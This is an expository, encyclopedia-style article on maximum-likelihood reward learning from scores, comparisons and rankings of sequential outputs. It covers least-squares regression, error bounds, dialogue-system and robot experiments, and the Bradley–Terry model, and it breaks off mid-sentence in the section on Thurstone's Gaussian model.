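# Maximum-likelihood reward learning from evaluations of sequentially generated outputs

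## Sequences, rewards, evaluations and likelihood

Maximum-likelihood reward learning is a family of statistical methods that use people's evaluations of finished outputs to estimate how much each part of an output was worth. A system builds these outputs step by step, as when a chatbot writes a reply or a robot chooses one movement after another. People then evaluate the results, perhaps by scoring them or picking the better of two. A model with adjustable parameters assigns a number to every step, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the evaluations people gave as probable as possible under the model. The best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a central framework for aligning large language models with human preferences. Builders of dialogue systems and robots used the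 same statistical methods some years earlier.

*Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Geist and colleagues, 2016) uses 1,734 conversations between real users and a spoken dialogue system that schedules appointments. Each user had a two-week calendar, and only one slot was free for both the user and the system, so finding it took several turns of negotiation. Afterwards the user filled in a questionnaire and rated the conversation from 1 to 10. Nobody rated the individual turns, which are what a designer would like to improve.

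### From steps to a return

The dialogue system is the generator, the part that produces outputs step by step. Each step is one turn, in which the system hears the user and then accepts a slot, proposes another, or checks that it understood. The complete conversation is a sequence. For a language model, the steps are tokens (words or fragments of words), and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). A generator is fixed when its own parameters stay the same throughout. It does not have to be good, and El Asri and colleagues point out that an expert can score the logs of any system already in use.

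The reward model is a function with adjustable parameters, written $\theta$, that gives each step a number, the step reward. The sum of the step rewards is the return. With invented figures, suppose the reward model deducts 0.5 for every turn, deducts another 1 whenever the speech recogniser rejects what the user said, and adds 10 for settling on an appointment. A successful conversation of six turns with one rejection then has a return of 10 − 3 − 1 = 6. One that drags on for twelve turns with three rejections gets 10 − 6 − 3 = 1. The parameters are the three figures 0.5, 1 and 10, and learning the reward means finding them from the ratings. In general form,

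$$R_\theta(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_\theta(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\tau$ is the sequence, $s_t$ the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ what the generator did there, and $r_\theta$ the step reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks the weight of later steps; at $\gamma=1$ the formula is the plain sum of the example.

Reward and return are terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and seeing what follows. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as learning a policy that comes close to maximising long-term reward, using noisy data and without an accurate description of the environment. Long-term reward here means the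 expected return. In the textbook problem the rewards come with the task, like points in a game. A conversation about appointments doesn't come with rewards, so somebody has to supply them. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the reward model as taking the place of the environment's reward, except that its designers learn it from human preferences.

El Asri and colleagues argue that the user's rating should count as a value for the whole sequence rather than as the reward for the last turn, because two conversations can end in the same state with similar scores and still have very different lengths. Modelling that value as a sum of step rewards spreads the score across the turns. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016) observe in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* that estimating the parameters from returns also gives the step rewards, since the same parameters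 appear in both. A single rating of 4 doesn't show whether the length or the misrecognised words annoyed the user, but a few hundred ratings can, if they cover conversations that were long without rejections or short with many.

All of this assumes that a rating depends on the conversation only through a sum of step rewards. Burchfiel and colleagues defend this as the natural counterpart of the assumption in reinforcement learning, which also maximises a sum. The comparison is fair but limited, because a designer can choose to maximise a sum, but whether people rate that way is an empirical question.

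Many reward models for language do not sum step rewards. In the most common design, according to Lambert, a language model with one small extra layer reads the prompt and the response and returns a single score. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, treat this score as the reward for the last step and set all other step rewards to zero, so that with $\gamma=1$ the return equals the score. For process reward models, annotators mark each step of a chain of reasoning as right or wrong, so no return is needed to connect the labels to the steps. Some models called reward models actually predict the return. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes one that uses 23 features of the dialogue so far and a candidate reply to predict the score from 1 to 5 that the user will give at the end. The chatbot's developers trained it on 4,340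 dialogues, all from users who had chosen to leave a score, and acknowledged this selection as a significant source of bias.

### The likelihood of the evaluations

An evaluation is a rater's report about one or more sequences, such as a score, a grade, a choice between two sequences or a ranking. The return does not determine the evaluation, since one user might give our six-turn conversation a 7 and another an 8, and the same user's rating might change from day to day. The link between return and evaluation must therefore be probabilistic. An evaluation model is the assumed probability of each possible evaluation, given the returns of the sequences shown. For the appointment system, it would turn a return of 6 into ten probabilities, one for each rating from 1 to 10, that add up to one. The model's form depends on what raters report. For numerical scores, it can be a bell curve around the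 return. For choices between two sequences, the probability of choosing one can rise with its return minus the other's. For ordered grades, the model can use a set of cut-offs.

Given values for $\theta$, the reward model determines the step rewards, the step rewards determine the returns, and the evaluation model assigns a probability to each rating that users left. The likelihood is the probability of the observed ratings as a function of $\theta$, with the ratings held fixed. It is not the probability that the parameters are correct, which would require a prior distribution over them. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of $\theta$ that maximizes the likelihood.

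If the ratings are independent of one another once the conversations are given, the likelihood of the whole set is the product of the individual probabilities. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to compute with, so statisticians take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, the log-likelihood. The logarithm always rises with its argument, so the best $\theta$ stays the same. For $n$ evaluations, where $e_i$ is the $i$-th evaluation and $\tau_{i,1},\dots,\tau_{i,k_i}$ are the sequences the rater saw, the general objective is

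$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p\big(e_i \mid R_\theta(\tau_{i,1}),\dots,R_\theta(\tau_{i,k_i})\big).$$

$k_i$ is 1 when a user rates a single conversation and 2 when they compare two. Software usually minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is also called cross-entropy loss when the evaluations are choices or grades. If the evaluation model has other unknowns, such as the spread of the scores or the position of the cut-offs, the algorithm can estimate them along with $\theta$. The formula omits the generator's probabilities because they do not depend on $\theta$ when the generator is fixed.

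Lambert warns that maximising the average log-probability of the observed evaluations differs from maximising their average probability. Suppose two users rated one conversation each. Their ratings have probabilities 0.60 and 0.05 under parameter setting A, and 0.30 and 0.30 under setting B. Setting A gives the higher average probability, but setting B gives the higher average log-probability.

| | First rating | Second rating | Average probability | Likelihood | Log-likelihood |
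|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.03 | −3.51 |
| Setting B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.09 | −2.41 |

A has the higher average, but B's likelihood is three times as high because A makes the second user's rating nearly impossible, and its good fit to the first user's rating does not compensate. The method heavily penalises any candidate that makes an observed rating nearly impossible, so a few careless ratings can shift the estimate a long way if the evaluation model does not allow for them.

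The analyst partly decides what counts as the evaluation. *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* (2023) starts from dialogues that have automatic scores rather than human ratings. Its RewardMLE objective uses only the order in which those scores place the dialogues, so the likelihood is that of a ranking. El Asri and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their users' ratings from 1 to 10, then used it to score simulated conversations from the number of turns, the rejections, the recogniser's confidence and the success of the booking. They learned the reward from these computed scores, so it reflects real users only indirectly.

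### Judging and demonstrating

A system can also learn a reward from people doing the task themselves. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) reviews several dialogue studies in which a human expert replaced the dialogue manager and selected each reply. Records of such choices are demonstrations. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) define inverse reinforcement learning as inferring a reward function that explains demonstrations.

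This too can be a maximum-likelihood problem, but the likelihood is that of the expert's own actions. Zeng and colleagues write the two objectives down one after the other. For evaluations, it is the log-probability of what the rater reported. For demonstrations, it is the log-probability of the action $a$ that the expert took in situation $s$, which for a single choice they model as

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(r_\theta(s,a)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{a'}\pi_0(a'\mid s)\,\exp\big(r_\theta(s,a')/\beta\big)}.$$

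Here $\pi_0$ is some default behaviour and $\beta$ sets how loosely the expert follows the reward. The sum in the denominator runs over everything the expert could have done, and Zeng and colleagues list having to know all these options as a limitation of the model. The appointment system has only four kinds of reply, so the sum is easy to compute. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size they report for the language model Llama 3, the number of possible 100-token responses has more than 500 digits. An evaluation model only has to assign probabilities to what the rater could have reported, which is one of ten ratings or a choice between two conversations.

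Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train a language model on demonstrations, avoids the denominator by leaving out the reward. It maximises the log-probability that the generator assigns to the expert's responses. It therefore estimates the generator's parameters and does not produce a reward function.

Burchfiel and colleagues describe their method as changing the expert from a demonstrator into a judge, who must score reliably but need not be good at the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, preferred judges because some behaviour is easy to recognise but very hard to demonstrate, such as that of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Burchfiel and colleagues also argue that a reward inferred from demonstrations need only reproduce the expert's behaviour and may fail in new surroundings, whereas regression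 on scores is meant to recover the expert's actual reward. It can do so only if the scores follow a sum of step rewards.

El Asri and colleagues tested how much scores improve learning on randomly generated decision problems with 100 states and five actions. They produced sequences with a policy that was optimal in some states and random in the rest. They gave the same sequences to their own method, which also received scores, and to two inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, Projection and SCIRL, which did not. With 300 sequences, Projection needed behaviour that was optimal in about 60% of states to do as well as the score-based method, and SCIRL needed about 40%. With 500 sequences, they needed about 80% and 55%. Scores therefore help when the recorded behaviour is mediocre, and help more as the data grow, but a set of near-perfect demonstrations may make them unnecessary. The scores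 in this test were true returns with noise added, so the results do not show how much of the advantage would remain with raters who judge in some other way.

### A short history

The probability models are much older than the systems that now use them. Thurstone published a model of comparative judgement in 1927. At about the same time, Zermelo proposed that each competitor has a strength and wins a pairing with probability proportional to it. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts how Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, which was then named after them. In 1959 Luce used a set of axioms to derive the version for choices among any number of items. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) traces this history.

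Dialogue researchers approached the problem through user satisfaction. The PARADISE framework of 1997 predicted satisfaction with a linear function of task completion and features such as dialogue length, and later work used the prediction as a reward. In 2012, Sugiyama and colleagues asked users to rank pairs of dialogues. The score-based methods of El Asri and Burchfiel followed between 2013 and 2016. Both use least squares, which gives the maximum-likelihood estimate when the noise in the scores is normally distributed with constant variance.

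In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They fitted a neural network to the choices of paid contractors, summing its step rewards over each clip. Their generator kept learning from the reward while the comparisons came in. Researchers later applied the method to language models, for summarisation in 2020 and for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, in 2022. In the tutorial that Zeng and colleagues published in October 2026, the reward-learning step still maximises the likelihood of observed preferences under the Bradley–Terry model.

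## Numerical scores and regression

A numerical score is the simplest evaluation to model. If a user's score for a conversation equals the conversation's return plus a random error with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, then the maximum-likelihood estimate is the same as the ordinary least-squares estimate.

### From Gaussian noise to squared error

Let $v_i$ be the score of sequence $\tau_i$, and suppose that $v_i=R_\theta(\tau_i)+\eta_i$, where the errors $\eta_i$ are independent, average zero and share one variance $\sigma^2$. A score that can take any value has a probability density instead of a probability:

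$$p(v_i\mid\tau_i)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{(v_i-R_\theta(\tau_i))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Taking logarithms and adding over the $n$ scores gives the log-likelihood

$$-\frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(v_i-R_\theta(\tau_i)\big)^2.$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the last sum, which has a negative factor. So for any $\sigma$, the $\theta$ that makes the scores most probable is the one that minimises the sum of squared differences between scores and returns. This holds for any reward model, including a neural network. Maximising over $\sigma^2$ as well sets it to the average squared difference left after the fit, which estimates how noisy the rater is.

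Other assumptions about the noise lead to other losses. With Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, maximum likelihood minimizes the sum of absolute errors. With noise that is uniform over a range of unknown width, it minimizes the largest absolute error.

Least squares can also work when the noise is not Gaussian. With enough data, it finds the average score of each kind of sequence, provided the reward model can represent those averages. The errors must average zero, but the exact shape of their distribution matters much less.

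### Step rewards from whole-sequence scores

The step rewards come out of the fit most easily when the reward is linear. Each step then has a list of $d$ features, $\phi(s_t,a_t)$, and the step reward is $\theta\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)$, a weighted sum of them. Since $\theta$ is the same at every step, it can move outside the sum over time:

$$R_\theta(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\theta\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)=\theta\cdot\mu(\tau),\qquad \mu(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t).$$

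The vector $\mu(\tau)$ holds the discounted total of each feature, and anyone with the log of the sequence can compute it without knowing the reward. Regressing the scores on these totals gives

$$\hat\theta=\Big(\sum_i\mu_i\mu_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\sum_i\mu_i v_i,$$

as long as the matrix has an inverse, and the same $\hat\theta$ then prices a single step. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) uses this estimator with a separate feature for every pair of state and action, so that the totals are simply counts of how often each pair occurred.

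For example, let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and suppose each step is either useful, with a true reward of 2, or wasteful, with a true reward of −1. A rater sees three two-step sequences and rounds each return to a whole number.

| Sequence | Useful total | Wasteful total | True return | Score | Fitted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| useful, useful | 1.9 | 0 | 3.8 | 4 | 3.98 |
| useful, wasteful | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.16 |
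| wasteful, useful | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.85 |

The two unknown rewards are $a$ and $b$. Setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero gives $5.42a+1.8b=9.5$ and $1.8a+1.81b=1.9$, so $a\approx2.10$ and $b\approx-1.04$. Both estimates are within 5% of the true rewards, even though the rater scored no individual steps.

The fit distinguishes useful steps from wasteful ones mainly because of the sequence with two useful steps. Without it, valuing useful and wasteful steps at 0.53 each fits the two remaining scores of 1 exactly. Those two sequences have nearly the same feature totals, so rounding errors of 0.1 and 0.2 are enough to erase the difference in value between useful and wasteful steps.

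The zero of the scale matters too. Suppose the rater adds 3 to every score, giving 7, 4 and 4. In each sequence the two totals add up to 1.9, so the regression adds 3/1.9, or 1.58, to both step rewards. A wasteful step now appears to be worth 0.54, and a system that maximised this reward could gain by prolonging the task with wasteful steps. Adding a constant to the regression solves the problem only if the sequences have different lengths, because otherwise the higher scores could equally come from a generous rater or from valuable steps.

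### Error bounds and the appointment system

The method first appeared under the name distance minimisation. In *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2013) applied it to 600 simulated conversations with a system that recommends restaurants. A formula scored each conversation, deducting points for missing or wrong information and for every turn. On other simulated conversations, the returns of the learned reward had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the formula's scores. The dialogue policy trained with the learned reward scored 0.06 on average, against 0.01 for a policy trained with the whole score as a reward at the end. Both averages have a margin of about 0.10, so the experiment gives little evidence of a difference between the policies.

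In 2016 El Asri and colleagues added a theory. They assume that some $\theta^*$ in the linear model is the true one and that each score is the discounted sum of its rewards plus noise with mean zero. The noise need not be Gaussian, but its tails must be no heavier than a Gaussian's, which is true of any bounded error. The sequences must be independent draws from one distribution, and no sequence's feature totals may be too extreme compared with the rest. The quality of the generator does not enter into it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average squared error of the step reward is then at most

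$$\frac{\lambda_M}{\lambda_m}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2\big(d+2\sqrt{d\ln(9/\delta)}+2\ln(9/\delta)\big)}{n},$$

plus terms that vanish faster than $1/n$. The average runs over whatever states the analyst cares about, and $\lambda_M$ measures how large the features are there. The important quantity is $\lambda_m$, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\mu\mu^\top$. It measures how much the sequences reveal about the combination of features on which they are least informative. In the worked example it is 0.36 with all three sequences and 0.005 without the one that has two useful steps.

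Ignoring the logarithms, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of features $d$ and shrinks in proportion to the number of sequences $n$. Halving the error itself therefore takes four times as many scores. A further theorem bounds the squared loss from acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. It multiplies the expression above by

$$\frac{2\,(C_{\pi^*}+C_{\hat\pi})}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

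where the two constants $C$ grow when the truly best policy or the learned one often visits states that have little weight in the average. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 100 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$, since a small mistake in the reward for a step repeats at every later step. El Asri and colleagues admit that the constants are hard to estimate in practice, so the bound describes how the error scales and won't tell a designer how many users to recruit.

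They then tested the method on the same kind of random decision problem as in the comparison with demonstrations, with step rewards between 0 and 1. A random policy produced sequences averaging about 100 steps. Each sequence's score was its true return at $\gamma=0.9$, between 0 and 10, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, rounded to a whole number. Over 50 problems, the loss from following the learned reward fell towards zero as the number of sequences rose from 100 to 1,000. They also varied the noise's standard deviation from 0 to 5, half the range of the scale, using 500 sequences. The method did well at low noise, but its results got steadily worse and less predictable as the noise increased.

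These results are better than the theory guarantees. Each of the 100 states had its own feature, so $d$ was 100, and at 95% confidence the bound applies only from about 5,900 sequences. However, the rater in the test fits the method's assumptions exactly. The rater's discount is also known, and it puts 88% of the total weight on the first 20 steps, so the later steps of these long sequences had little effect on the scores.

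The experiment with the appointment system is closer to practice, although it used real users' ratings only to fit the scoring model and simulated everything after that. A simulated user had a random preference for each of 30 time slots and accepted only its five favourites. The simulated speech recogniser got 10% of words wrong. A system that chose its replies at random first held conversations with this user. The scoring model rated them, and regression converted the ratings into step rewards. A reinforcement learning algorithm then learned a policy from 5,000 more simulated conversations, and El Asri and colleagues tested it on another 2,000. They repeated the procedure 100 times and compared the average results with those of a handwritten policy, which always repeats back what it understood and then accepts any slot whose value to the system is high enough.

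| Policy | Estimated score | Turns | Rejections | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 8.27 | 6.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Learned from 500 conversations | 8.37 | 5.6 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Learned from 1,000 conversations | 8.42 | 4.9 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Learned from 1,500 conversations | 8.45 | 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Task completion here is the user's preference for the chosen slot plus half the system's preference for it, with a maximum of 1.5. The learned policy lowers task completion by a tenth and shortens conversations by almost two turns. El Asri and colleagues call this a better compromise, and the scoring model's estimate is 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale. But no real user rated a conversation with the learned policy. If the scoring model overstates how much people dislike long conversations, the policy has learned to end conversations too early and book worse appointments.

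### Judging routes on a satellite image

The guarantee in Burchfiel and colleagues does not assume that the sequences are independent samples from a distribution. Let $\delta$ now be the largest error in any score and $\varepsilon$ the largest gap between a score and its fitted return. Suppose that the truly best policy and the learned policy, which is best under the learned reward, both have average feature totals in the convex hull of the rated sequences' totals, meaning that each is a weighted average of those totals. Then the learned policy's true return is at most $2(\delta+\varepsilon)$ below that of the truly best policy.

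The bound holds because, inside the hull, the learned value of any policy is off by at most $\delta+\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the learned reward undervalues the best policy and overvalues the policy that maximizes it, each by that amount. In the worked example, $\delta$ is 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.16, so the loss can't exceed 0.73. The actual loss is zero, because the learned reward still assigns higher values to useful steps.

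The condition is harder to meet than it looks. If every rated walk across a landscape strayed into the trees at some point, a walk that keeps to the road throughout, which is what the designer hopes to get, may lie outside the hull. The error can then grow with the walk's distance from the hull. An analyst can check where the learned policy lies, but would need the true reward to locate the best policy.

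Burchfiel and colleagues divided a satellite photograph into 1,350 squares and assigned them rewards by hand, from 10 for road through 1 for grass to −10 for trees. A program simulated the judge by computing true returns and distorting them. They measured success as the true value of the learned policy divided by the value of the best policy, after shifting all rewards so that the worst square counted as zero. With five terrain features and 30 random walks, the method kept more than 0.8 of the best value even when the judge could give only five different scores. With random errors of up to 100% of each score, it reached almost 0.8 after nine walks.

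The shift makes these figures look a little better than they are. After it, grass is worth 11 and road 20, so a policy that never left the grass would still get 0.55 of the value of one that never left the road. Even so, nine very noisy scores are remarkably little data for estimating five unknown rewards.

In another test, Burchfiel and colleagues replaced the five features with about 63,000 general image measurements. Least squares has no unique solution with 30 scores and 63,000 parameters, so they added the lasso, a regularisation penalty on the sum of the parameters' absolute values that sets most of them to zero. With noiseless scores, the learned policy achieved more than 88% of the best value after 30 walks.

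Because so much depends on which sequences the judge sees, it would help to design them, for instance by looking for a policy whose average feature totals fill a gap in the data. Burchfiel and colleagues prove that finding a policy with given totals is strongly NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They show that any fast method would also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard puzzle in which variables must be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, and each condition can be satisfied in three ways. In their construction, a path leads to a random condition and the policy picks one of the three ways to satisfy it. The feature totals can cancel to zero only if the picks never require the same variable to be both true and false.

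The proof works only for policies that always take the same action in the same state. A randomised policy can cancel the totals by tossing a coin, whether or not the puzzle has a solution. The search over randomised policies is a linear program, which computers solve quickly, as long as the designer knows how actions lead to new states. In conversations with a human user, the designer usually lacks that knowledge, which is probably the bigger obstacle.

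### One score for many steps

Linear features are a restriction that modern reward models do without. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analyse least squares on whole-sequence totals for any finite class of reward functions that contains the true one. For sequences of $H$ steps with totals between 0 and 1, they show that the learned reward misjudges the value of a policy by at most an amount proportional to

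$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. $C$ measures coverage one step at a time, as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some situation and how often the generator of the rated data did.

Coverage of single steps is much easier to get than coverage of whole sequences. Suppose a generator chooses between two actions at random for 20 steps, and the new policy always takes the first action. At each step the new policy takes that action twice as often as the generator did, so $C$ is 2. Over all 20 steps, the new policy produces its sequence about a million times as often as the generator did. Before this result, theorists commonly expected learning from totals to depend on the larger ratio.

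In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculate how much data is needed when each sequence has only a single score. With step rewards between 0 and 1, learning a near-optimal policy requires a number of sequences proportional to $H^4$, where $H$ is the number of steps in a sequence. Doubling the length of the conversations can therefore require sixteen times as many ratings. This is one factor of $H$ more than with a reward for every step, and no algorithm can do better in general. Their hardest case has two actions and completely predictable transitions, so the difficulty comes from combining many rewards into one number.

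All of this depends on the score being a sum. Ren and Xie also treat outcomes that count only if every step succeeds, such as a proof, where one wrong line makes the whole proof invalid. The number of sequences needed can then grow like $2^H$ for $H$ steps, or about a million for 20 steps, even with good coverage.

Least squares alone did badly on long human conversations. In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) used 1,656 video calls between people, averaging half an hour each. After each call, the participants reported how positive they had felt. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give every turn a reward, minimising the squared difference between the reported feeling and the sum of the rewards. This reduced the squared error by 30% compared with always predicting the average rating. But the rewards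 varied little from turn to turn, even between turns that made the listener look happy and turns that did not.

When Lee and colleagues used these rewards to train the language model Llama 2, it got worse. Crowd workers said they would talk to the original model again in 28% of cases and to the retrained one in 11%. Adding a second signal from the listener's facial expressions raised the figure to 42%. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) repeated the comparison on the same calls, and plain least squares again lowered the share, from 16% to 2%. The paper instead has a large language model read the transcript and divide the rating among the turns, then trains a reward model on the resulting numbers. That raised the share to 20%, or 21% with descriptions of the listener's voice and face.

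The principle of least squares may not be the cause, since other features of the experiment could also explain the result. The calls averaged 159 turns, so each rating had to determine many rewards. To save computation, Lee and colleagues also estimated each sum from a random sample of turns. Squaring an error that includes sampling noise adds the variance of the sampled sum to the loss, and that variance is smallest when all turns in a conversation have the same reward, so the shortcut itself favours flat rewards. Finally, the ratings concerned conversations between people, but the reward was then used to judge a language model's replies.

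### Where the bell curve does not fit

A Gaussian model of scores assigns probability to scores above the top of the rating scale. If a conversation has a return of 9.8 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the model puts 42% of its probability above 10, the highest score a user can give. The limit lowers the average score of sequences with high returns. Suppose the rater in the worked example has a scale that stops at 4 and also scores a fourth sequence, with three useful steps. Its return is 5.42, but its score is 4. Least squares now gives 1.68 for a useful step and −0.62 for a wasteful one, compared with 2.10 and −1.04 before. The estimate for a useful step falls because the regression treats the 4 as an ordinary score, although the rater could not give a higher one.

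Rounding usually does less harm. In the tests on random decision problems, it added only about 1/12 to a noise variance of 1. With a very consistent rater, however, the rounding error depends only on the return. The rater gives the same sequence the same score every time, so averaging repeated ratings does not remove the error.

An evaluation model can describe both effects directly. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a given value. A rater who adds Gaussian noise to the return and then rounds will report the score $k$ with probability

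$$\Phi\left(\frac{k+\tfrac12-R_\theta(\tau)}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{k-\tfrac12-R_\theta(\tau)}{\sigma}\right),$$

except that the highest score also takes everything above it and the lowest everything below. Maximising this likelihood no longer penalises a return of 5.42 for a score of 4 on a scale that ends there. It still treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, an assumption that models for ordered categories drop.

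The shared variance $\sigma^2$ is another simplification, since raters agree more on some answers than on others, and some raters are consistently stricter. A reward model can predict a variance for each output along with the mean, but then the choice between likelihood and squared error matters again. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) tried both on ratings of several attributes. One version drew a random score from the predicted distribution and minimised its squared error. On average that error is the squared error of the mean plus the predicted variance, so training always pushes the variance down, and the predicted spread shrank to around 0.01. The version with the full Gaussian likelihood kept a reasonable variance, because a very small variance makes any rating far from the predicted mean very improbable.

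*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) likewise gives a language model one output for the mean and one for the variance, but trains it mostly on comparisons and uses scores only after sorting them into three classes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for each rating on a finite scale instead of using a bell curve. Its accuracy is 2.9% to 7.4% higher than that of earlier reward models.

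### Regression reward models for language

Plain regression is still used for language models. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) and *CleanRM* (2026) both start from single responses with numerical ratings and focus on ratings that are wrong. The optimal-transport work can use squared error or binary cross-entropy, which suits ratings between 0 and 1. Both losses are smallest on average when the prediction equals the mean rating, but with cross-entropy the prediction normally passes through a logistic function, which keeps it between 0 and 1. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses squared error for a target that combines the correctness of the verdict with the quality of the written critique, and clips the predicted quality to its permitted range.

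These models assign each response a single score, so the regression does not have to divide a score among steps. Without step rewards, the difficulties with long conversations do not arise.

Human ratings can be used directly to train a good reward model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) fitted a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to ratings of helpfulness and scored 93.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Fitting all five rated attributes gave 92.4. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives a reason to expect good results on such a test. It proves that reducing the squared error of the scores also lowers an upper bound on how often the model puts a pair in the wrong order. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that regression performed much better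 than training on comparisons across many base models, using the same HelpSteer2 responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* also combined the two kinds of data, and fitting the ratings first and then the comparisons raised its RewardBench score to 93.7.

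## Comparisons and rankings

A strict rater may give a conversation a 5 where a generous rater gives it an 8, but both may agree that it went better than another. Raters who compare conversations make only that judgement, so they don't need a common scale. The evaluation model must then convert the two conversations' returns into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other.

### From noisy returns to choices

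Suppose a rater perceives each sequence's return with a random error and picks the sequence that seems better. Zeng and colleagues call this a random utility model. Let the errors be independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Such an error falls below $z$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-z})$. If sequence A seems to be worth $x$, then B seems to be worth less with probability $\exp(-e^{-(x-R_B)})$. Averaging over everything A might seem to be worth gives

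$$P(A\succ B)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(x-R_A)}\exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-R_A)}\big)\exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-R_B)}\big)\,dx .$$

Substituting $u=e^{-x}$ leaves the integral of a simple exponential, and the result is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}=g(R_A-R_B),\qquad g(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and $g$ is the logistic function. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, call $e^{R}$ an item's strength, and each item's probability of winning is proportional to its strength. Adding the same amount to both returns doesn't change the probabilities.

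Suppose raters prefer A in 8 of 10 comparisons. With $\Delta=R_A-R_B$, the log-likelihood is $8\log g(\Delta)+2\log g(-\Delta)$, and its derivative is $8-10\,g(\Delta)$. The derivative is zero when $g(\Delta)=0.8$, so the estimate is $\Delta=\ln(0.8/0.2)=\ln 4\approx1.39$, which means A has four times B's strength. The standard error is about 0.79, so ten comparisons give only a rough estimate of the difference. If raters had preferred A in all ten, the estimate would have grown without limit.

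### What one training step does

For a comparison in which the rater chose sequence $c$ and rejected sequence $r$, the loss is the negative log-probability of that choice:

$$L(\theta)=-\log g(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=R_\theta(\tau_c)-R_\theta(\tau_r).$$

Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\big(1-g(\Delta)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau_c)-\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau_r)\big].$$

A training step moves the parameters against this gradient, which raises the chosen sequence's return and lowers the rejected one's. The update is weighted by the probability that the model assigned to the rejected sequence, so the weight is 0.05 if the model gave the rater's choice a probability of 0.95, and 0.9 if it gave that choice 0.1.

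Because a return is a sum, each update affects the rewards of every step in both sequences. Steps that appear equally in both cancel out, so the model learns only from what differs. If the reward is linear in the features, the method reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two sequences' feature totals. In the appointment system, comparing short conversations with long ones would reveal the penalty for an extra turn. If both conversations in every pair had the same number of turns, adding a constant to all undiscounted step rewards would leave the likelihood unchanged, so the comparisons could not show whether an extra turn helps or hurts.

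### Gaussian noise instead

Thurstone's model gives the rater Gaussian errors. If each has standard deviation $s$, their difference has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,s$, and

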